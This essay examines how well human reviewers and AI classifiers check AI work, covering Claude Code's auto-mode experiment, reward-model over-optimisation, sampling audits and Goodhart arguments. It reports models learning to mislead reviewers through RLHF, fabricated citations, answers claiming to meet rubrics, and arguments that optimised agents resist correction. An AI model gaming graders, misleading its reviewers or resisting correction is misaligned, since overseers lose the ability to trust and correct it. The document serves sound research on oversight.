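The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", an AI classifier checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of check.

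Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other missed, so readers can work out how often both stopped a command and how often both missed it.

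| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Prompt fatigue could explain the decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random. Testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, since testers let through about 83% of the commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, or may not have cared about the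 consequences in a test environment.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default on several paid plans. The post also promotes auto mode as a way to leave the agent working for longer, and says that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

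The experiment leaves out several things that matter for review in general:

- It does not report false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.
- The planted commands were clearly dangerous. Reviewers of finished code or advice have to find subtler mistakes.
- The testers were not protecting their own work, and reviewing was not their main task. A specialist who does nothing but review might do much better.

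According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking them. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, people reject it 39% of the time. They may be more careful when they make fewer, larger decisions, though they may also be rejecting plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

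Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

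### People can make good work worse

Even an attentive reviewer may not improve the work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial from Yale University with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did professional tasks, such as analysing an A/B test or evaluating a supplier's contract, either without AI or with one of 13 LLMs. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if their work scored 5 or more.

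For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders score what the models produced without human help. The last column of the table shows how the average grade changed with a tenfold increase in training computation, a rough measure of how advanced a model is.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Change with ten times the training computation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 | – |
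| People with AI | 4.34 | −0.03 |
| AI alone | From about 3.3 to above 6, depending on the model | +0.51 |

People did better with AI than without it, but those with the strongest models did no better than those with the weakest. They improved on what a weak model could do alone, but when they had a strong model, they handed in worse work than it would have produced without them. Someone with one of the best models could probably have earned the bonus by submitting its first answer unchanged.

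The flat result is fairly uncertain. It comes from 167 pieces of work, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.27. The interval for AI alone is about +0.2 to +0.8, so the two barely overlap. Both intervals were calculated as if the pieces of work were independent, but many came from the same model, so the intervals are probably too narrow. A commenter on *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's post about the trial, said the flat line seemed to depend on two outlying models.

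In a separate analysis in the paper, grades on these tasks rose by about 0.4 points for each year of model progress. However, the analysis included the people without AI and gave them the earliest date, so the rise may reflect only the benefit of having any AI.

In *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026) interprets the trial as showing that quality stops improving once human review enters the workflow. But participants wrote their own submissions with access to a chatbot, rather than reviewing finished work. The AI-only grades were for the model's reply to a single prompt containing the full task. A participant who asked only for an outline, or pasted in half the task, may never have seen the answer that would have scored 6. Merali writes that the cause is unknown and that the experiment was not designed to find it. In one task, managers did have to correct a report that an analyst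 had apparently written with AI, but the comparison with AI alone excluded this task because it required other tools.

The trial is therefore evidence against assuming that a person working with a strong model will do at least as well as the model alone. Similarly, the UK doctors did worse with an LLM than the LLM did alone. The trial is much weaker evidence about reviewers who can only approve a finished answer or send it back, because they can't rewrite a good answer into an average one.

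*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people and AI together do better as the AI improves, provided people judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, a better AI can make the joint result worse. If they underrate it, the result still improves, but more slowly. The remedy would then be to help people judge when to rely on the AI rather than to remove them from the work.

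People may also notice faults that AI misses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members about a trial of AI reviews of research papers at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Of those who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. These opinions about reviews of research papers support using both human and AI reviewers, but they don't show how much either adds to checking AI's own work.

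Researchers could test review directly by randomly assigning finished AI outputs to no review, to reviewers who can only approve or reject them, or to reviewers who can edit them. Experts who did not know which outputs were in which group would then grade them all, including any rejected work after someone had redone it. Even if review did not improve the grades, a company might still want a human to sign off because, as Fuqua notes, review can also establish who is accountable.

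### Losses that don't show in the output

Even a careful reviewer can't see what a better system would have achieved. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent got a $100 budget. The agents then negotiated with each other on Slack without human involvement.

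Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods according to the results of one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so no one actually bore the losses from being represented by Haiku.

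Across the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it was selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when it was buying. These are substantial differences when the median price was $12. At the real market's average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person, having Haiku would cost someone about $14 in all:

2.7 × 2.68 + 2.7 × 2.45 ≈ $14.

A narrower comparison used 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

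Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These ratings may be right, since $38 may be a fair price for a broken bike even if a better negotiator could have got $65. But a user who wants the best price learns little from a fairness rating.

Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets, without saying which models had represented them, and asked them to rank these. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. The difference was not significant (p = 0.345), but with only 28 people the test could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. The evidence that people didn't notice a difference is therefore weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices with Haiku. The participants were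 volunteers from Anthropic's staff, and the price estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Someone reading the negotiation over the bike would have seen an offer, a counteroffer and an agreed price of $38, with no obvious mistake. The loss was visible only because Anthropic had also used another model to sell the same bike. In an ordinary market the bike sells only once, so a company would have to randomly assign users to different models and compare the prices they get.

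### When agents can do more than people can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, set out what happens to an economy if AI gets cheaper faster than checking does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people can.) Their model compares two costs for every task. One is the cost of having an AI agent do it, c_A, and the other is the cost of having a person verify the result, c_H. An agent is affordable if it costs less than a worker's wage, w. Verification is affordable if it costs less than B, the most that anyone is willing to pay for a check. This gives three shares:

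- m_A, the share of tasks that agents can do affordably (c_A < w)
- m_H, the share of tasks that people can verify affordably (c_H < B)
- s_v, the share of tasks for which both are true.

Any single conversation on the service with ten million daily conversations is easy to check, but checking them all can be unaffordable. If reviewers earn $20 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1, which a company won't pay when it earns five cents from the conversation.

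Catalini and colleagues call m_A − m_H the "measurability gap". The share of tasks that agents can do affordably but people can't afford to check is m_A − s_v. The two can differ, as in the invented example below.

| | Today | Agents improve | Reviewers also lose expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can do affordably, m_A | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| People can verify affordably, m_H | 50% | 50% | 40% |
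| Both, s_v | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Agents can do, but people can't afford to check, m_A − s_v | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Measurability gap, m_A − m_H | −10 points | 40 points | 50 points |

Today's gap is negative, but a tenth of tasks are still open to unchecked automation. When agents improve, the share of tasks they can do with an affordable check (s_v) rises from 30% to 50%, but the share open to unchecked automation rises faster. In the model, more computing power pushes the share of tasks that agents can do (m_A) towards 100%, while s_v can never exceed the share that people can afford to verify (m_H). Eventually, unchecked agents could do every task that people can't afford to verify.

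The last column shows a further effect. In the model, the cost of verification is

c_H = w × (time until the truth comes out) / (reviewer's experience).

A compiler reports some coding errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to become apparent. Experienced reviewers can spot problems sooner, but they gain much of that experience by doing the work themselves. If agents take over junior jobs, fewer people will learn enough to check the agents' work. The researchers suggest simulated practice as a substitute for that experience, and better monitoring tools to reveal mistakes sooner.

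Firms may use agents even when checking their work costs too much. Suppose a worker can do a task reliably for $50, while an agent costs $1 and a proper check of its work costs $60. Without the check, the agent has a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the firm $500 and other people $10,000. The firm's expected cost is then $6, so it saves money by using the agent unchecked, but the expected cost to other people is $100.

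| Option | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $50 | $50 |
| Agent, checked | $61 | $61 |
| Agent, unchecked | $6 | $106 |

The firm saves $44 by using the unchecked agent, although society as a whole would be better off with the worker. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would choose the worker or look for a cheaper check. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour stricter liability and insurance requirements, which make firms willing to spend more on verification.

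The model does not estimate any of these shares from data. It predicts a widening gap largely because it assumes that computing power keeps growing while verification depends on scarce human experience. That assumption seems reasonable when people check outputs by reading them. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from MIT's business school on the same research, Murray says that AI now produces more code than people can realistically audit and that companies often ship it anyway. The assumption is weaker for tasks where people have found a way to check that takes less human effort.

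### Checking without reading everything

Checking work is often much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Catalini and colleagues accept this and give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples. They add that people don't need to understand how an agent reached a result if they can verify it.

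A check that takes less time than doing the work by hand can still take far longer than producing the work with AI. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write and one hour to check. If AI writes it in a minute, checking takes up nearly all of the total time. If each reader has to check the report independently, 20 readers would spend 20 hours on it, twice as long as a person would take to write it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers, where a writer organises the reasoning once but every reader who wants to rely on it has to work through it again. Publishing a trusted check that others can reuse would avoid much of this repeated work.

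Software tests and formal proofs can remove the need for people to read AI work, at least for the properties they cover. A test that runs in a second can check every new version of a program. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* argues that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but that certifying the work becomes the bottleneck where mistakes are serious and hard to see. Someone still has to decide whether a test covers what users need, and training a system to pass the test may make the test less reliable. No one has a test that can immediately show whether advice about leaving a job is right.

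Many outputs also don't need checking. If someone asks for a rhyme for a birthday card, they can judge the result themselves and a bad one does little harm. Suppose only 1% of the ten million daily conversations are serious enough to need a reviewer. The work falls to

100,000 × 3 / 60 = 5,000 hours a day,

or 625 reviewers on duty, which a large company could afford. The difficulty is finding the right 1%. A user who asks about a headache may seem to have a minor problem until someone asks how suddenly it began. Choosing conversations by how serious they look also won't find losses like those in Project Deal, where each sale was small and nothing in the negotiation looked wrong.

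## What happens to a check when a system is optimised to pass it

A company that has people review every output might still release many wrong answers. If it trains or selects a system to produce outputs that reviewers approve, the outputs that reach users are no longer typical of those used to test the reviewers.

### Picking the best of 50

Take a system that drafts answers and a reviewer who scores each draft. Of all the drafts, 54% are right and pass, 2% are wrong but convincing enough to pass, and the reviewer rejects the other 44%. If the system writes one draft per question and releases it whenever it passes, the share of released answers that are wrong is

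2 / (54 + 2) = 3.6%.

Now let the system write 50 drafts per question and release the one with the highest score. Developers call this best-of-n sampling, and it is one of the simplest forms of optimisation. Assume that convincing wrong drafts score above right ones, perhaps because they leave out the doubts an honest answer would include. A wrong answer then wins whenever at least one of the 50 drafts is wrong but convincing, and the chance of that is

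1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The reviewer is as careful as before and applies the same standard. The table shows how the ranking affects the share of released answers that are wrong.

| Score of convincing wrong drafts | 1 draft | 10 drafts | 50 drafts | 200 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above right drafts | 3.6% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| Equal to right drafts | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Below right drafts | 3.6% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

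If right answers score highest, optimisation removes nearly all the errors. If they don't, hiring more reviewers helps only if the new ones make different mistakes. A thousand reviewers who are all fooled by the same 2% of drafts will reach the same verdict as one. A reviewer fooled by only 0.2% of drafts lowers the error rate to about 10% when the system writes 50 drafts, but the rate returns to 63% when it writes 500.

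An auditor who sampled the one-draft system would correctly report an error rate of 3.6%. That figure would no longer be true once the developer switched to 50 drafts, even with the same model and reviewer.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. In its theoretical model, a measure that puts the very best answers in the wrong order looks acceptable under light training, but quality collapses as training continues. A measure that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one under moderate training, even if it misjudges everything else. It therefore makes sense to test a check on the highest-scoring outputs as well as on a random sample.

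Something like the top row of the table has happened in competition mathematics. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses another team's system, in which a model writes a proof, a grader running on the same model criticises it, and the model then revises it. On 28 of 30 hard problems, the system produced a proof that got full marks from the grader five times in a row. A separate grader, which had a human solution to compare the proofs with, marked most of them completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the first grader's instructions, which explains why grading each proof five times did not help.

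The paper's system takes each doubtful step out of the proof and has fresh copies of the model try to prove both the step and its negation. Human experts gave it more than twice the score of the older system, which used the same underlying model.

### Over-optimisation curves

Developers often train an assistant to score well on a preference model, also called a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as a system is optimised to raise that score. Paying people to judge the results at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the gold model, optimised systems to score well on the smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

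They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gold score R, counted from the original model's average, followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

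reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α reflects how much real quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the flaws in the smaller reward model cancel that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts per question | Distance d | Real quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
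| 50 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. But the experiment used a gold model instead of human judges, so it left out any gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. The researchers also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

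*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and shows that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more a developer can safely optimise after collecting more feedback. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

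√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. For the smallest reward models, a formula with log M instead of its square root fitted about equally well. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish fast. A large model again stood in for people.

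Many developers now use an AI grader to mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark a separate set of answers every 20 steps. Scores from both graders rose at first, but the score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from the training grader climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger grader fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

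If one grader were harsher than the other by a fixed amount, the two scores would still move together. The researchers could not fully rule out that the stronger grader made more mistakes as the answers changed. Other studies help explain how the training score can rise. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that graders sometimes give credit for content that is missing from the answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric as it trained, even when they left out the derivation or explanation the question asked for.

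Training against a rubric doesn't always have this result. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the trained models also scored higher with two judges that were not used in training and were not given the rubric. The gains were small, for example from 0.637 to 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Does training on approval mislead people?

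*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges, whereas the experiments above all used models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program. The reviewers saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

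| Task | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Question answering, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Reviewers approved more of the outputs after training, but the share that was correct barely rose. The error rate on the reading questions was 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing because each question had only two possible answers. Reviewers seemed to try at least as hard as before, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. They usually checked programs with a few simple tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed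 the reviewers' tests and were harder to read.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in that paper's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the answer was right.

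Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer base model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. This fits the example of the 50 drafts, because a reward model given the evidence is more likely to score right answers highest.

They repeated only one of the three versions and used no human reviewers. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short, but they did not rerun that task. The original figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't see the truth, as when a user rates advice about a headache before finding out what caused it.

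No one appears to have published a repeat with human reviewers and models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources greatly increased fabrication in the trained models but not in the originals. A simple scoring model that used only surface features, without checking whether the sources existed, scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

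Naboulsi's verdict on whether the training reward caused this is "possibly, but not proven". The trained models may just be better at following an instruction to give citations, even when they have none to give. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

### The argument that mistakes concentrate where reviewers miss them

In May 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute set out a more general argument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are concerned with AI agents that do alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Their argument about optimisation has five steps:

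1. For some tasks there is no clear test of success, and people's judgement of the results is wrong in systematic ways.
2. Developers train agents on these tasks using human approval, so the agents learn to produce work that looks right to people.
3. This training discourages the mistakes that people notice and does little about the others. The remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
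4. People who review the finished work have similar blind spots to the people who trained the agent, so they miss the same mistakes.
5. In most fields, later experience exposes such mistakes. In alignment research, it may come too late, because the mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

They conclude that the research could survive extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

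The third step needs care because a higher concentration of hidden mistakes doesn't necessarily mean there are more of them. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 answers.

| | Before training | After training that only removes visible mistakes | After training that also adds hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes reviewers catch | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes reviewers miss | 50 | 50 | 90 |
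| Share of mistakes missed | 25% | 71% | 82% |

In the middle column, the mistakes are far more concentrated, but reviewers let through no more of them than before. Users are worse off only in the last column. Wen and colleagues' results look like the last column, but the repaired experiment suggests that outcome isn't inevitable. Even the middle column is a problem for auditors, because their reviewers find 20 mistakes instead of 150, which makes it look as if nearly all the mistakes have gone when more than a third remain.

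The second step is weaker when developers can train on something other than approval. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled reviewers far less often. People also shape their own work to get it past reviewers, so the comparison with human research depends on how much more strongly AI training rewards doing this. Bowkis and colleagues think it does so more strongly, but they do not measure the difference. They also accept that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch.

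The fifth step of the argument is usually the weakest for assistants that help ordinary users. If someone sets an exam, the results will expose a tutor that seems excellent but teaches nothing. The argument applies more strongly to advice whose results take years to appear, and to harms too rare for a trial to detect.

### The claim that optimisation needs a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a "principled limit" on optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their reasoning runs as follows:

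1. Training never produces exactly the system that the training objective calls for, because models, data and computing power are all finite.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy, since nobody can write down everything a developer wants.
3. There is therefore always a discrepancy between what training rewards and what the developer wants. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on whether extreme values are more common in the discrepancy or in true quality.
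4. Nobody can find out in advance which is more common, or at what point optimisation becomes harmful. For general-purpose systems, harm is a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow in so many ways.
5. Highly optimised agents will tend to protect themselves and resist correction, since that helps with almost any goal. Passing the breaking point could then mean an irreversible loss of control.

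The third step relies on mathematical results that distinguish "benign", "weak" and "strong" versions of Goodhart's law. These treat an answer's score as its true quality plus an error. In the benign case, quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, so on average half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, however high the score goes. In the weak case, a few answers have such large errors that they take the top places whatever their quality, and further selection becomes useless. In the strong case, those answers are also worse than average, so selection does harm. The convincing wrong drafts that outscored right ones are a simple example.

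The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that a discrepancy exists, and a small one might never matter. The results behind the third step cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which case applies isn't evidence that the worst case does. Maier and colleagues base their argument for the strong case on the number of ways a general-purpose system can go wrong, and they don't measure any real system. They also acknowledge that some philosophers dispute the fifth step.

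Developers who can't predict the breaking point can still notice it. Yang and colleagues saw the stronger grader's score peak and could have stopped there. Stopping at the peak works if the stronger grader is trustworthy and the damage is reversible. It would not help with a system that had already escaped human control, the case that most worries Maier and colleagues.

As a remedy, they suggest stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent. But if the breaking point can't be located, nobody can tell whether a particular limit is strict enough. The argument supports leaving a margin of safety but doesn't show how large it should be.

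### When the outcome measure becomes the target

A developer who trains on outcomes instead of approval can still have these problems. Outcomes are harder to fake than ratings, but a developer can train only on a record of the outcome, such as a survey answer or a test score. A system can improve that record without improving the outcome.

An AI tutor might be trained to raise students' scores on a test taken 30 days later. Suppose the course has 100 topics, the test covers 20 of them, and a student has time to learn 40. If the tutor chooses those 40 evenly from across the course, the student scores 40% on the test and knows 40% of the course. Training might favour a tutor that drills only the 20 tested topics and spends twice as long on each. The student would score 100% on the test but know only 20% of the course.

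Reported well-being can rise even if nobody feels any different. If 60 users score their lives at 8 out of 10 and 40 score theirs at 4, the average is 6.4. If the assistant's behaviour makes half of the unhappy users stop answering the survey, the average becomes

(60 × 8 + 20 × 4) / 80 = 7.0.

An assistant could also raise the figure by cheering people up just before the survey, or by persuading them to give their lives a higher score. Training that rewards high scores could produce any of this behaviour without an intention to cheat, as may have happened with thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update.

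A randomised trial that uses the same measure does not solve this. It would correctly show that the tutor raised test scores from 40% to 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that students had learned more of the course. Following up everyone in the trial would remove the distortion from missing answers, but it would not reveal that the tutor had taught to the test.

### Defences, and how they wear out

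The most direct defence is to keep some measures out of training. The tutor's developer could train on the 30-day test and judge the result with an exam on other topics, written by someone else. But a developer can still optimise for a measure without training on it, by using it to choose between versions. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each exam result by about a point (a standard error of 1), the highest-scoring version will on average appear about 1.9 points better than it is. To estimate its real benefit, the developer needs another exam that wasn't used to choose it. A held-out measure also has to differ in substance, since a reworded survey will probably have the same flaws as the original.

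Using several measures makes it harder to raise them all by a trick. In the 50-draft example, a second check that caught nine out of ten convincing wrong answers would cut them from 2% of drafts to 0.2%. This works only if the second check can spot what the first one misses. AI graders are a particular concern because they often share errors, so a second one may miss the same things. If the developer then optimises against both checks, the system can eventually find wrong answers that pass both, as it did with the better reviewer when it wrote 500 drafts.

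Delayed tests help detect gains that fade. Cramming, for example, may raise a student's score at 30 days but have little effect on it at six months. However, more people drop out before a later test, and the developer may have replaced the AI tutor by then. To get results sooner, developers may train a separate model to predict the six-month score from early data. That prediction is another proxy, and optimising the tutor to raise it can exploit the prediction's errors instead of improving what students remember.

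Rotation changes what the system is rewarded for, so that no single trick always earns reward. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. In their main test on science questions, the stronger grader's score still fell after its peak, but by less (18.0 and 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without rotation). With their smallest model, ignoring half the medical criteria brought no improvement.

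Rotation can fail partly because criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is independently left out half the time, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Keeping or dropping all three together lowers that to 50%, and Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria in this way. But the criteria still come from a fixed set, so a system can still learn tricks that satisfy most of them.

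New questions give more protection if the developer doesn't see them too early. For the tutor, outside examiners could wait until training has finished, then draw topics from the whole course and set the exam once. If the developer uses the results to improve the next version, the examiners will need to write a new exam for it.

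## Checking samples by hand and the rest with AI

No one will read most of what a large AI service produces. A random sample can still put a bound on how common a failure is, and an AI grader can score the conversations that people don't have time to read, provided people check some of its scores.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of an assistant's conversations contain some failure, and a team reads n conversations picked at random. The chance that none of them contains the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants the highest rate that could still plausibly give a clean sample, and the usual standard for "plausibly" is a 5% chance:

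(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 supports the claim "under 1%" with 95% confidence, because a sample of that size would be clean less than 5% of the time if the rate were 1% or more. To support "under one in 100,000", the team needs about 300,000 clean conversations. The 100 reviewers who could read 16,000 conversations a day would take 19 days to check them, and they would have to start again after each model update.

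If the sample isn't clean, the limit rises.

| Failures found | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit with 300 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 2.6% |

The team has to set the sample size before anyone starts reading, because a team that stops when its figures look good will tend to stop when chance has made them look better than they should. The sample also has to be drawn from everything the claim covers, so a claim that includes users who write in Swahili can't be supported by three hundred problem-free conversations in English.

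The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure in front of them. If they notice only a share s, the limit becomes 3 / (n × s). The testers who approved commands for Claude Code stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones. With reviewers that poor, the limit after 300 clean cases would be

3 / (300 × 0.136) ≈ 7.4%.

Full-time reviewers may well do better, but a team that doesn't know its own s can't say what its clean sample means.

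### Reading more where the risk is higher

Reviewers who read conversations at random spend most of their time on low-risk ones, such as requests for recipes and birthday rhymes. A team can instead group conversations by risk, read a larger share of the risky ones, and then correct the overall results for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the service has ten million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them contain disastrous advice. A simple filter flags 1% of all conversations as risky, including 900 of the 1,000 bad ones. The team reads 8,000 flagged conversations and 8,000 unflagged ones.

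| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| With disastrous advice | 900 | 100 |
| Read by the team | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Bad ones the team expects to find | 72 | 0.08 |
| Conversations that each one read stands for | 12.5 | 1,237.5 |

A purely random sample of 16,000 would have turned up one or two bad conversations, so the team now has far more examples to learn from. To estimate the total, it multiplies each find by the number of conversations it stands for. With 72 finds in the flagged group and none in the other, the estimate is

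72 × 12.5 + 0 × 1,237.5 = 900 a day.

Without the weights, the team would report 72 bad conversations in 16,000, or 0.45%, which is 45 times the true rate.

The estimate is also more precise. Its standard error, the typical distance from the truth, falls from about 790 conversations a day to about 370. But if the filter flagged only half of the bad conversations, the standard error would be about 790 again, as with random reading, because finding one more or one fewer bad conversation among the unflagged ones changes the estimate by more than 1,200.

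For the same reason, the team can't skip the unflagged group. Even if it reads 8,000 unflagged conversations and finds no failures, by the rule of three the failure rate there could be as high as 3 in 8,000. That would be about 3,700 bad conversations a day, four times as many as the team found in the flagged group. Most of the reading should go to the flagged group if the aim is to find failures and fix them. But to estimate how many failures there are, the best number to read from each group is proportional to its size times the square root of its failure rate, which here means about 3,700 flagged conversations and 12,300 others.

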